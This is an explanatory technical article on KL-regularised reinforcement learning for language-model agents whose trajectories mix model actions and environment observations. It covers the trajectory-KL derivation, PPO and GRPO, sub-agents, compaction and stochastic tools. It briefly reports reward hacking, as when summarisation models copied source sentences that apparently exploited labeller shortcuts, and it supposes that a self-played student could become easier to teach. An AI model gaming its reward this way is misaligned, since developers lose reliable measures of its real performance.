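# KL-regularised reward for language-model agents whose trajectories include environment observations

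## A language model that acts in turns, and the reward it is trained on

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out a task by alternately writing text and receiving text from outside, such as search results, the output of a program, or a reply from a user. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule or a second model assigns each attempt a numerical reward, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more probable. The usual objective also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of an earlier copy. This penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so researchers call the objective KL-regularised.

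The KL-regularised objective was first used in language modelling for systems that write a single response and stop. An agent's trajectory also contains environment observations, which the model did not write, and the formula needs some care when these appear between the model's own outputs.

### One episode, labelled

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models to answer questions using a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. In one episode they print, the model has to find where the company that distributed XXXTentacion's single "Revenge" is based. The model writes a line of reasoning and a search query. Software detects the marker that closes the query, runs the search and appends the result to the text, and the model continues writing from there.

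| Symbol | Content | Where it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | The question, with instructions | Dataset | Prompt |
| $a_1$ | Reasoning, then a query about the single's distributor | Model | Action tokens |
| $o_1$ | A passage that names Empire Distribution | Search engine | Observation tokens |
| $a_2$ | Reasoning, then a query about Empire's location | Model | Action tokens |
| $o_2$ | A passage that places its headquarters in San Francisco | Search engine | Observation tokens |
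| $a_3$ | Reasoning, then the answer: San Francisco, California | Model | Action tokens |

The final answer matches the stored one, so the episode earns a reward of 1. A mismatch would have earned 0.

A token's label depends only on where the token came from. For example, when the model writes neither a query nor an answer, Jin and colleagues' software inserts a first-person sentence to the effect that the last action was incorrect and needs rethinking. This sentence reads like the model's own reasoning, but it counts as an observation because the model did not sample it.

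The *policy* $\pi$ is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over the next token or the next action given the *history* $s_h$, which is everything so far. The history starts as the prompt, $s_1 = x$, and grows by one *turn* at a time, so $s_{h+1} = (s_h, a_h, o_h)$. A turn is one action, often hundreds of tokens long, and the observation that follows it. The policy samples the action, $a_h \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_h)$, and the environment supplies the observation, $o_h \sim P(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h)$. The *environment kernel* $P$ gives the probability of each possible observation given the history and the latest action. The *trajectory* $\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{H-1}, a_H)$ is the whole record after $H$ turns, the last of which has no observation.

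*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses this set-up for agents that write Python code and read what the interpreter prints. There, $P$ is almost deterministic, since the same code gives the same output. When the agent interacts with a human user instead, $P$ spreads its probability over many replies.

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, argue against treating the full history as the state. They trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles with a compact description of the current position in place of the accumulated moves. Accuracy on Sokoban, a box-pushing game, was 76.1 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent when the model was given the accumulated moves. Software can write out a Sokoban board in full but can't do the same for the state of a web search, and the work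 on search and tool use discussed here conditions on the history.

### KL divergence and the single-response objective

The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which the penalty measures divergence. It is usually a frozen checkpoint, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) gives the common options as the pretrained model or one that has since gone through supervised fine-tuning, that is, training on example responses. At a given history $s$, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

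$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, with the average taken under $\pi$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose that after reading a question the model can do one of two things, search or answer from memory. The reference policy does each with probability 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.8 for searching and 0.2 for answering. Then

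$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193 \text{ nats}.$$

Swapping the two policies gives 0.223, so the order matters, especially at extreme probabilities. A policy that always searches has a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ from this reference, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite because the reference sometimes takes an action that the policy never takes. The penalty uses the divergence of the policy from the reference, so it stays bounded when the policy drops an action that the reference sometimes takes, and becomes infinite only when the policy takes an action that the reference never takes.

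For a model that writes one response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The *penalty coefficient* $\beta$ sets how much reward offsets one unit of divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses an early version of this penalty for language models, replacing the reward of each sampled response with $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Averaged over samples from the policy, this equals the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The penalty on a single sample can be negative. In the example above, answering from memory has a log-ratio of $\ln 0.4 \approx -0.92$, so that sample receives a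 bonus. Implementations commonly spread the log-ratio over the tokens of the response and add the reward at the end, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

One reason for the penalty is that the reward is usually a flawed measure of what the developers want. Ziegler and colleagues took their reward from a second network, trained on human comparisons of texts. Such a network is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and they wanted the penalty to keep the policy within that range. When they let a small model drift further from its starting point on a task that rewarded cheerful text, the reward went up and the writing became less natural. Even with the penalty, their summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspect that this exploited shortcuts their human labellers took.

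A rule that checks the final answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward, but it can still misjudge a solution. Xiong and colleagues point out that faulty reasoning can still produce the correct number. The rule can also reject a sensible answer. One of the failures that Jin and colleagues list is the reply "Weezer" to a question about the title of Weezer's debut album. The retrieved passage describes the album as self-titled and often known as "The Blue Album", but the stored answer was "The Blue Album".

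The other reason for the penalty is to preserve what the model could already do. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes it as a way to keep the model from drifting too far from a reference model that may be a generalist. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier findings that a stronger penalty reduces over-fitting and forgetting on tasks outside the training set, and they add that it lowers performance on the tasks inside it. The penalty is common, but some developers omit it, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* cites several papers that report better results with no KL term.

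### The objective over several turns

For an agent, Xiong and colleagues put a divergence at every turn and add them up. With $\beta$ for the coefficient that they write as $\eta$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\,x,\; a_h \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_h),\; o_h \sim P(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h)}\Big[\, r(\tau) \;-\; \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\Big].$$

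When $H = 1$, this reduces to the single-response case. With more turns, the expectation is over observations as well as actions, and each divergence is evaluated at a history produced by both the policy and the environment.

The earlier example extends to two turns. At the first turn the divergence is 0.193 nats. The model searches with probability 0.8, and the search engine then returns a useful passage nine times in ten. The policy and the reference behave almost alike after a useful passage (0.05 nats) and quite differently after a useless one (0.60 nats). If the model answers at once, the episode ends with no further divergence. The expected total is then $0.193 + 0.8\,(0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.60) \approx 0.277$ nats.

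The size of the penalty depends on $\beta$. Jin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, so 0.277 nats reduce a reward of 1 by less than 0.0003. Under the objective as written, a policy would have to accumulate 1,000 nats over an episode before the penalty cancelled the reward for a correct answer.

Other authors write the penalty as a single divergence between two distributions over whole trajectories. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call that version standard in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. The two versions agree because $P$ is the same under both policies and cancels from the ratio of the two distributions.

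### The old policy in PPO and GRPO

Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Both compare the policy with another model, the *old policy* $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is the recent copy of the policy that generated the current batch of training data.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older of the two. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take many gradient steps on each batch of data, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch. PPO keeps track of the gap with the ratio $\rho_t = \pi(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $t$ counts action tokens. It multiplies the ratio by an *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$, an estimate of how much better that token turned out than the policy's average from the same point, and maximises the mean of

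$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good token's probability above 1.2 times its old value doesn't increase the objective further, and neither does lowering a bad token's probability below 0.8 times its old value. After the training steps on one batch, the current policy becomes the old policy for the next batch. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while using neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, which is worse than a random policy.

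Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps PPO's clipped ratio but computes the advantage differently. It samples a group of attempts at the same prompt from the old policy, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The group mean replaces the extra network that PPO needs to predict the average outcome. If two attempts out of five succeed, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so every action token in a successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.22 and every action token in a failed one about −0.82. The standard GRPO implementation also adds the reference penalty directly to the loss as a KL term, whereas PPO for language models usually includes the log-ratio to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the reward, before computing the advantages, as *Reinforcement Learning from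 Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

Clipping limits how much the policy changes on one batch of data, while the reference penalty applies to its total distance from the reference checkpoint, however slowly it moved there. Suppose training starts from a reference policy that chooses an action with probability 0.5, and keeps favouring that action. If the clipping limit is 1.2 times the old policy's probability, the first batch gives no incentive to go beyond 0.6. The old policy is then updated to 0.6, so the limit becomes 0.72 for the second batch and 0.864 for the third. If the policy reaches each limit, its ratio to the reference is 1.73 after three batches, even though no batch moved the ratio to the old policy past 1.2, and clipping does not stop it from growing further. An algorithm can use one without the other. Zou and colleagues set the reference penalty to zero but still measure each update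 against a frozen old policy.

The terminology adds to the confusion. Schulman and colleagues also tested a "KL penalty", but theirs used the old policy and reversed the arguments, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$. Its best score was 0.74. Jin and colleagues write that GRPO samples its group from the reference policy, but their formula correctly uses the old policy. The two policies are the same for the first batch if training starts from the reference policy, and they differ after that.

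### What observations leave open

A language model assigns a probability to every token of the passage about Empire Distribution, just as it does to the tokens it wrote itself. The reference policy does too, and its probabilities are different. A program that computes log-ratios over the whole sequence will therefore measure a divergence on text that neither model produced. Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved tokens out of both the policy loss and the KL penalty. Xiong and colleagues describe earlier methods that treated outside messages as if the model had written them.

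The KL term also depends on the choice of reference model. A frozen reference keeps the agent close to its initial checkpoint throughout training. If the developers instead replace the reference at every iteration, as Xiong and colleagues do in one variant, each update stays small, but the policy can move far from that checkpoint over many updates. A checkpoint that was never trained on search results may also be a poor standard for how the agent should act after receiving them.

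The size of the divergence depends on whether it is measured per token, per turn or per episode. A drift of 0.01 nats per action token comes to 2 nats over a turn of 200 tokens, and to 20 nats over ten such turns. The multi-turn objective uses the total, whereas Jin and colleagues average their clipped term over the action tokens in a trajectory, so its scale does not depend on length. A limit that seems strict per token can be loose for the episode. An agent that learns to search more often will accumulate divergence over more turns, even if its behaviour at each turn stays equally close to the reference.

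## Why the environment cancels from the policy ratio

The per-turn and whole-trajectory versions of the penalty are equal because the environment kernel cancels from the policy ratio. The proof is short, but it requires conditions that some agent systems don't meet.

### The derivation

Fix a prompt $x$. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions and observations, each given what came before. Zou and colleagues write the model's factors and the environment's factors separately:

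$$p_\pi(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\; \prod_{h=1}^{H-1} P(o_h \mid s_h, a_h).$$

The second product stops at $H-1$ because no observation follows the last action. Now suppose that the reference policy acted in the same environment. It would produce this trajectory with probability $p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)$, which has $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of $\pi$ and the same kernel factors. The ratio of the two is

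$$\frac{p_\pi(\tau \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} = \frac{\prod_h \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\,\prod_h P(o_h \mid s_h, a_h)}{\prod_h \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)\,\prod_h P(o_h \mid s_h, a_h)} = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)}.$$

The numerator and denominator are probabilities of the same trajectory, so each factor $P(o_h \mid s_h, a_h)$ appears in both with identical arguments. These factors are nonzero because the trajectory occurred, so they cancel. This is useful because nobody can write down the probability that a search engine returns a particular passage or that a user types a particular reply. To compute the ratio, a developer needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to text the policy wrote.

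The trajectory KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over trajectories that the policy generates. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)}\Big].$$

Take one term of the sum and hold the history $s_h$ fixed. Nothing that happens after $a_h$ affects this term, so the only thing left to average over is the action, which the policy samples from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_h)$. That average is by definition the KL divergence at $s_h$. Averaging over histories as well gives

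$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim p_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\Big].$$

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) proves this as Lemma 3.1, for a model that converses with a random partner. The step is older than language-model agents. Montgomery and Levine (2016) used it in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* for controllers of simulated robots, where $P$ is the physics of the robot and its surroundings. The cancellation let them express a limit on how far a controller's trajectories could move in one update through the controllers' own action probabilities. It does not require the Gaussian noise that their final formula relies on.

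The same argument works inside a turn. The model writes an action of $L_h$ tokens one at a time, so

$$\pi(a_h \mid s_h) = \prod_{j=1}^{L_h} \pi(a_{h,j} \mid s_h, a_{h,<j}).$$

Between two tokens of an action there is no environment to speak of. Each new token simply extends the text, and, as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes in a related proof, the environment responds only after the last one. Lang and colleagues treat this as a special case of their result, with single tokens as the actions and an environment that does nothing. The trajectory KL then becomes a sum over action tokens:

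$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{L_h} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h, a_{h,<j})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_h, a_{h,<j})\big)\Big].$$

This sum includes the token that ends the turn, since the model chooses when to stop. Observation tokens appear only to the right of the conditioning bar. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines an agent's likelihood the same way, treating observations as context to which the policy assigns no probability.

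### A search that can miss

The kernel is gone from the ratio but not from the average. Lang and colleagues make this visible by writing the trajectory KL as

$$\sum_{s} \rho^{\pi}(s)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $\rho^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that the policy reaches history $s$. The environment helps to determine that probability.

Take again an agent that can search or answer from memory, now with different probabilities. At the first turn the reference policy searches with probability 0.2 and the trained policy with probability 0.6, a divergence of $0.6 \ln 3 + 0.4 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.382$ nats. The search misses with probability 0.3. After a miss, the reference searches again with probability 0.1 and the policy with probability 0.5, a divergence of $0.5 \ln 5 + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.511$ nats. The two policies behave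 identically everywhere else. The policy reaches the history that contains a miss with probability $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = 0.382 + 0.18 \times 0.511 \approx 0.474 \text{ nats}.$$

If the search engine gets worse and misses with probability 0.6, the weight on the second divergence doubles to 0.36 and the total rises to 0.566 nats. Neither model has changed. Listing the possible trajectories gives the same totals:

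| Trajectory | Probability ratio, policy to reference | Policy's probability with 30% misses | Policy's probability with 60% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Search, find the passage | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Search, miss, search again | 3 × (0.5 / 0.1) = 15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Search, miss, give up searching | 3 × (0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 1.67 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
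| Average log-ratio (trajectory KL) | | 0.474 nats | 0.566 nats |

The ratios in the second column do not depend on the miss rate. The environment affects only how often each ratio occurs. The trajectory KL for this pair of models ranges from 0.382 nats when the search never misses to 0.688 nats when it always misses.

The histories have to come from the trained policy. The reference policy searches less often and would reach the miss with probability only 0.06. Weighting the second divergence by 0.06 gives 0.413 nats, which is not the trajectory KL. Running the trained policy in the real environment gives the right weighting, because each history is then sampled with the correct probability. Montgomery and Levine used explicit formulas instead, so they had to fit a model of the robot's dynamics to recorded data even though the dynamics cancel from the ratio.

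*Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) makes the same point about GRPO. When the reward comes only at the end, the multi-turn loss, including its KL term, is the single-response loss on the model's own tokens, concatenated across turns. The losses still differ in the contexts those tokens follow, which the interaction determines.

Later turns must also count in full. Reinforcement learning often multiplies later terms by a discount factor below 1, but Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the penalties at individual states add up to a divergence over trajectories when that factor is exactly 1. Discounting the second turn of the example by 0.9 would give 0.465 nats.

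Whether the environment is random or predictable can still matter after its factors cancel. Xiong and colleagues cancel the same factors inside a loss that compares pairs of trajectories, and show that this loss can lead away from the best policy when observations are random. That problem comes from the form of the optimal policy, and the ratio is still correct.

### One kernel for both policies

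The proof used four conditions. Both policies act under the same kernel, and the trained weights influence observations only through the actions. Both models condition on the same token history, and the reference gives nonzero probability to every action the policy takes.

If the reference faced a different kernel $P'$, each observation would add a term of its own:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{(s_h, a_h) \sim p_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h)\,\|\,P'(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h)\big)\Big].$$

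When $P' = P$, this is zero, which restates the cancellation. The condition holds by construction in ordinary training because the reference policy never runs a search. Training software gives it the policy's trajectories and records the probabilities it assigns to the policy's actions. The trajectory KL therefore compares the policy with what the reference would do in the policy's environment.

For this reason, the cancellation still holds when a tool changes over time. Suppose engineers rebuild the search index halfway through training and the miss rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Both policies face the same index on any given day, so the kernel still cancels, and no additional text counts as an action. But the measured trajectory KL rises from 0.474 to 0.566 nats, and a developer who watches only that number could conclude that the policy had drifted. Also measuring the divergence on a fixed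 set of histories would show that it had not. Trajectories from before the change also contain too few misses to estimate the divergence under the new index.

When a tool keeps its state between episodes, such as a database that several attempts write to, what one attempt reads depends on what the policy did in the others. The reference policy would have left different contents behind. The kernel still cancels for a single attempt if both policies are compared from the database's state at the start of that attempt and no other attempt changes it before the attempt ends. Comparing the two policies' effects on the database requires treating all the attempts that share it as one trajectory that includes every attempt's actions. Resetting the database before each attempt avoids the problem.

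### Sub-agents and simulated users

*AOrchestra* (2026) treats delegation between agents as a tool call. A main agent, the orchestrator, hands a subtask to a sub-agent and receives an observation in return. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the sub-agent ends its run with a submit action, and the orchestrator receives the submitted result as its observation.

This labelling is correct if the sub-agent's weights are frozen. All its reasoning and tool calls, however long, are then part of $P$ and cancel. This holds even if the sub-agent is a frozen copy of the checkpoint the orchestrator started training from, because cancellation depends on whether the weights change during training. *TeamTR* (2026) uses the same algebra for a team of language models updated one at a time. The likelihood ratio before and after an update contains only the factor for the model that changed, since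 its teammates' factors stay the same and cancel.

The cancellation fails when the sub-agent runs on the weights being trained and the comparison replaces those weights with the reference weights everywhere, including in the sub-agent. The observation's distribution then differs between the two sets of weights. Suppose a sub-agent carries out the search in the example and fails with probability 0.3 on the current weights and 0.6 on the reference weights. The divergence is $0.3 \ln 0.5 + 0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.4} \approx 0.184$ nats. A penalty on the orchestrator's tokens alone gives 0.474 nats. Because the orchestrator delegates with probability 0.6, that penalty misses $0.6 \times 0.184 \approx 0.110$ nats of the true total of 0.584.

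Computing the missing term directly is infeasible for real text because a sub-agent can arrive at the same report through a vast number of runs. The practical remedy is to treat every token the sub-agent samples as an action token, conditioned on the sub-agent's own context. The outputs of the sub-agent's tools remain observations. The report counts once, when the sub-agent writes it, because copying it into the orchestrator's context is a fixed operation that adds nothing to the ratio. The resulting sum is the exact KL divergence for the expanded record. It is at least as large as the divergence for the orchestrator's record, since discarding part of a record cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

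A developer could instead compare the trained orchestrator with a reference orchestrator that uses the same, current sub-agent. The sub-agent's factors then cancel, and the orchestrator-only penalty is exact for that comparison, but it doesn't limit how far the sub-agent moves from its reference. To keep the whole system close to the reference, the penalty has to include the sub-agent's tokens.

A sub-agent can belong to the environment for only part of training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes a frozen stage followed by a joint one in Moonshot AI's training of the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model, which can start up to 100 sub-agents. If the sub-agents are fixed in the first stage and learn in the second, they belong to the environment only during the first. According to the survey, the full algorithm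 is not public, so outsiders cannot check which tokens any KL term covers.

Simulated users follow the same rule. Lang and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini to create a dialogue environment in which a teacher guides a student through a topic, and they used their algorithms to train the much smaller T5 model. A student played by a separate, fixed model is part of $P$, even if its replies are unpredictable. If the policy in training also plays the student, the student's replies are actions, conditioned on the student's instructions and view of the conversation. These replies change during training even if they are left out of the loss, because every update on the teacher's tokens changes the weights that produce them. The student could become easier to teach, which would raise the reward, and a penalty on the teacher's tokens alone would not include that change.

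### Summaries and deleted reasoning

A long task can produce more text than the model's context can hold. *Context compaction* replaces the older part of the history with a summary so that the agent can continue. In *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), software appends a fixed instruction when the remaining space falls below 10,240 tokens, and the policy writes a summary. The software then builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary and usually the last two turns.

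The policy samples the summary, so its tokens are action tokens, although the summary appears in the new context alongside tool outputs and can easily be mistaken for an observation. The rule that assembles the new context is the same for both policies, so the kernel cancels as long as the summary counts as an action. If the summary is labelled an observation, what is treated as the environment changes with the trained weights, and the total omits the divergence between the two models' distributions over summaries.

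Li and colleagues include summary tokens in the training objective, and they also test a variant that leaves them out of the loss. In another experiment, they kept the coding model fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. Accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, was 55.5 per cent with the best summariser and 49.0 per cent with the worst, a gap of about 13 of the 200 tasks they used. The summarisers were different models rather than successive versions of one policy, and the experiment does not measure the missing divergence. Even so, the gap makes it hard to regard the summary as a neutral formatting step. The method is also used in industry, to train the open GLM-5.2 model.

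The decision to compact can be an action too. In *AutoCompact* (2026), the model itself calls a compaction tool, and the training signal covers both that decision and the summary. A fixed length threshold, as in Li and colleagues' system, is part of the environment, as is the message *Mosaic* (2026) uses to require a final answer once the context is full. In Lang and colleagues' formal set-up, a tool-using agent's state can be a running summary of earlier results. They place this summary in the state transition, so their lemma applies when something other than the trained policy writes it. If the policy writes it, the summary has to be treated as an action instead of as part of the transition.

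Compaction also affects the condition that both models see the same history. After a compaction, the policy chooses its next action from the shortened context, so both models have to be scored on that context. Scoring the whole episode in one pass, with the original history left in place, would compute the probabilities of later actions from a context the policy never had. *AutoCompact* avoids this by splitting the trajectory wherever the earlier context is rewritten, so that the context only grows within each segment. *Mosaic* writes summaries in a separate session, where the policy is given its history as a numbered record with its earlier thinking shown as plain text, so the reference has to be given the same record. The tokens must match as well as the wording, because decoding text and encoding it again can change them.

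In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) deliberately use different histories. They compare one model's token probabilities given a summary with its probabilities given the full history, over the same later actions and observations. The environment still cancels, because a tool's reply depends on what the agent did and not on what remains in its context. The divergence is generally above zero even though the weights are identical. Jiang and colleagues use it as a training signal, both to reward summaries that preserve the model's behaviour and to train the actions that follow. Compared with reinforcement learning on the task reward alone, this raised scores by 4.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark, and by 4.3 on SWE-bench Verified. This divergence is different from the reference penalty. A developer who scored the policy on the summary and the reference on the full history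 would get the sum of the two, and could not tell how much of it came from changes to the model and how much from a poor summary.

Deleted reasoning is a related case. Some agent software removes the model's earlier reasoning from the context at each new turn and keeps its tool calls and answers. Write $c(s_h)$ for the shortened history. If the software applies the same rule to both policies, the kernel cancels and the ratio becomes

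$$\prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_h \mid c(s_h))}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid c(s_h))}.$$

The reasoning still counts as part of the action at the turn where the policy wrote it, even though later turns do not contain it. Leaving it out can hide almost all the divergence. Suppose the model in the search example first writes either that it needs to look something up or that it already knows the answer, and then acts accordingly. Given that reasoning, both models assign the matching tool call or answer a probability close to 1, so the log-ratio of the call or answer is close to zero. The policy searches three times as often as the reference, but nearly all of the 0.382 nats at the first turn come from the reasoning tokens.

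### Actions the reference never takes

As in the single-response case, the divergence is infinite if the policy takes an action that the reference never takes. The model's raw probabilities don't normally cause this, because a language model's output layer gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, at least before rounding. Software can cause it, for example by restricting the reference to a list of permitted tools or by setting the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero before computing the ratio, and one forbidden token is enough to make the divergence infinite. *TeamTR* notes that its inequalities remain formally valid in that case, but an infinite bound no longer limits anything.

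The environment also affects the trajectory KL. If the reference in the search example never searched a second time, the trajectory KL would be infinite at any miss rate above zero. If the search engine never missed, the policy would never reach the history where the two models assign different probabilities to a retry, and the trajectory KL would be 0.382 nats.

A positive probability can still be very small. If the reference gives an action a probability of one in a million and the policy always takes it, that choice alone contributes 13.8 nats.

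## The best policy when observations are random

For a model that writes one response and stops, the KL-regularised objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta).$$

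In a deterministic environment, an agent's best policy can be found by reweighting whole trajectories in the same way, $p^*(\tau) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\exp(r(\tau)/\beta)$. If observations are random, this reweighting also makes observations that lead to high reward more probable, but a policy can't change the probability of an observation given the earlier trajectory and the agent's latest action.

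### A sure reward against a coin flip

Suppose an agent can submit a partial answer, which always earns 0.5, or query an unreliable tool. Half the time the tool returns the full answer and the agent earns 1. Otherwise the tool returns nothing and the agent earns 0. The reference policy chooses each option with probability 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.25.

| Trajectory | Reference probability | Reward | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Reweighted probability |
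|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the partial answer | 0.50 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.210 |
| Query, tool succeeds | 0.25 | 1 | 54.60 | 0.776 |
| Query, tool fails | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.014 |

The reweighted distribution queries the tool 79 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of those queries succeed, whereas the real tool succeeds only 50 per cent of the time. Both options have an expected reward of 0.5, so the best policy stays at the reference's 50/50 split, because moving away from it would increase the divergence without raising the expected reward.

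If a developer used the table's 79 per cent query rate with the real tool, the expected reward would still be 0.5. Subtracting a penalty of 0.045 for the divergence of 0.179 nats would leave an objective of 0.455. Trajectory reweighting does more harm when the tool rarely succeeds. At a 12 per cent success rate, it still queries the tool in half of all episodes, for an expected reward of 0.31, whereas the true optimum queries it in 18 per cent and has an expected reward of 0.43.

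The objective is sound, but the error comes from maximising it over all trajectory distributions, including those that no policy can produce in this environment. The kernel cancels from the trajectory KL only when both distributions use the same kernel, and the reweighted distribution changes the coin's probabilities. Its total divergence from the reference is 0.656 nats, of which 0.476 come from the change to the coin. At $\beta = 0.25$, the penalty for this divergence is small compared with the gain from near-certain success, so the reweighted distribution scores 0.717 on an objective where no real policy can exceed 0.5. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise explains that the trajectory formula can fail with stochastic tools because an unrestricted reweighting can change outcomes outside the policy's control.

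The same numbers would be right if the model, rather than the environment, determined the outcome of the coin flip. Suppose that instead of querying a tool, the model writes one of two candidate answers, the reference gives them equal probability, and only one is correct. The table doesn't change, but the policy can now learn to write the correct answer 98 per cent of the time. Whether a random event is an action or an observation therefore affects the optimal policy as well as how the penalty is calculated.

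*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the trajectory formula to software tasks. It justifies this by saying that the environment is deterministic and that both policies give zero probability to any trajectory the environment cannot produce. This is enough in a deterministic environment, because the reference already excludes every impossible observation. The same argument would not work for the unreliable tool, where success and failure are both possible and the reweighting wrongly changes their odds.

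### Where the distinction comes from

The problem is older than language-model agents. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, were trying to infer what reward a person or machine is pursuing from its behaviour. Earlier work, including Ziebart's own from 2008, had chosen the most random distribution of behaviour that fitted the data, and had dealt with random environments by averaging over future states after building the distribution. The 2010 paper argues that this is inadequate for an agent that learns each state only when it arrives. Its replacement is a *causally conditioned* distribution,

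$$P(A \,\|\, S) = \prod_{t} P(A_t \mid S_{1:t}, A_{1:t-1}),$$

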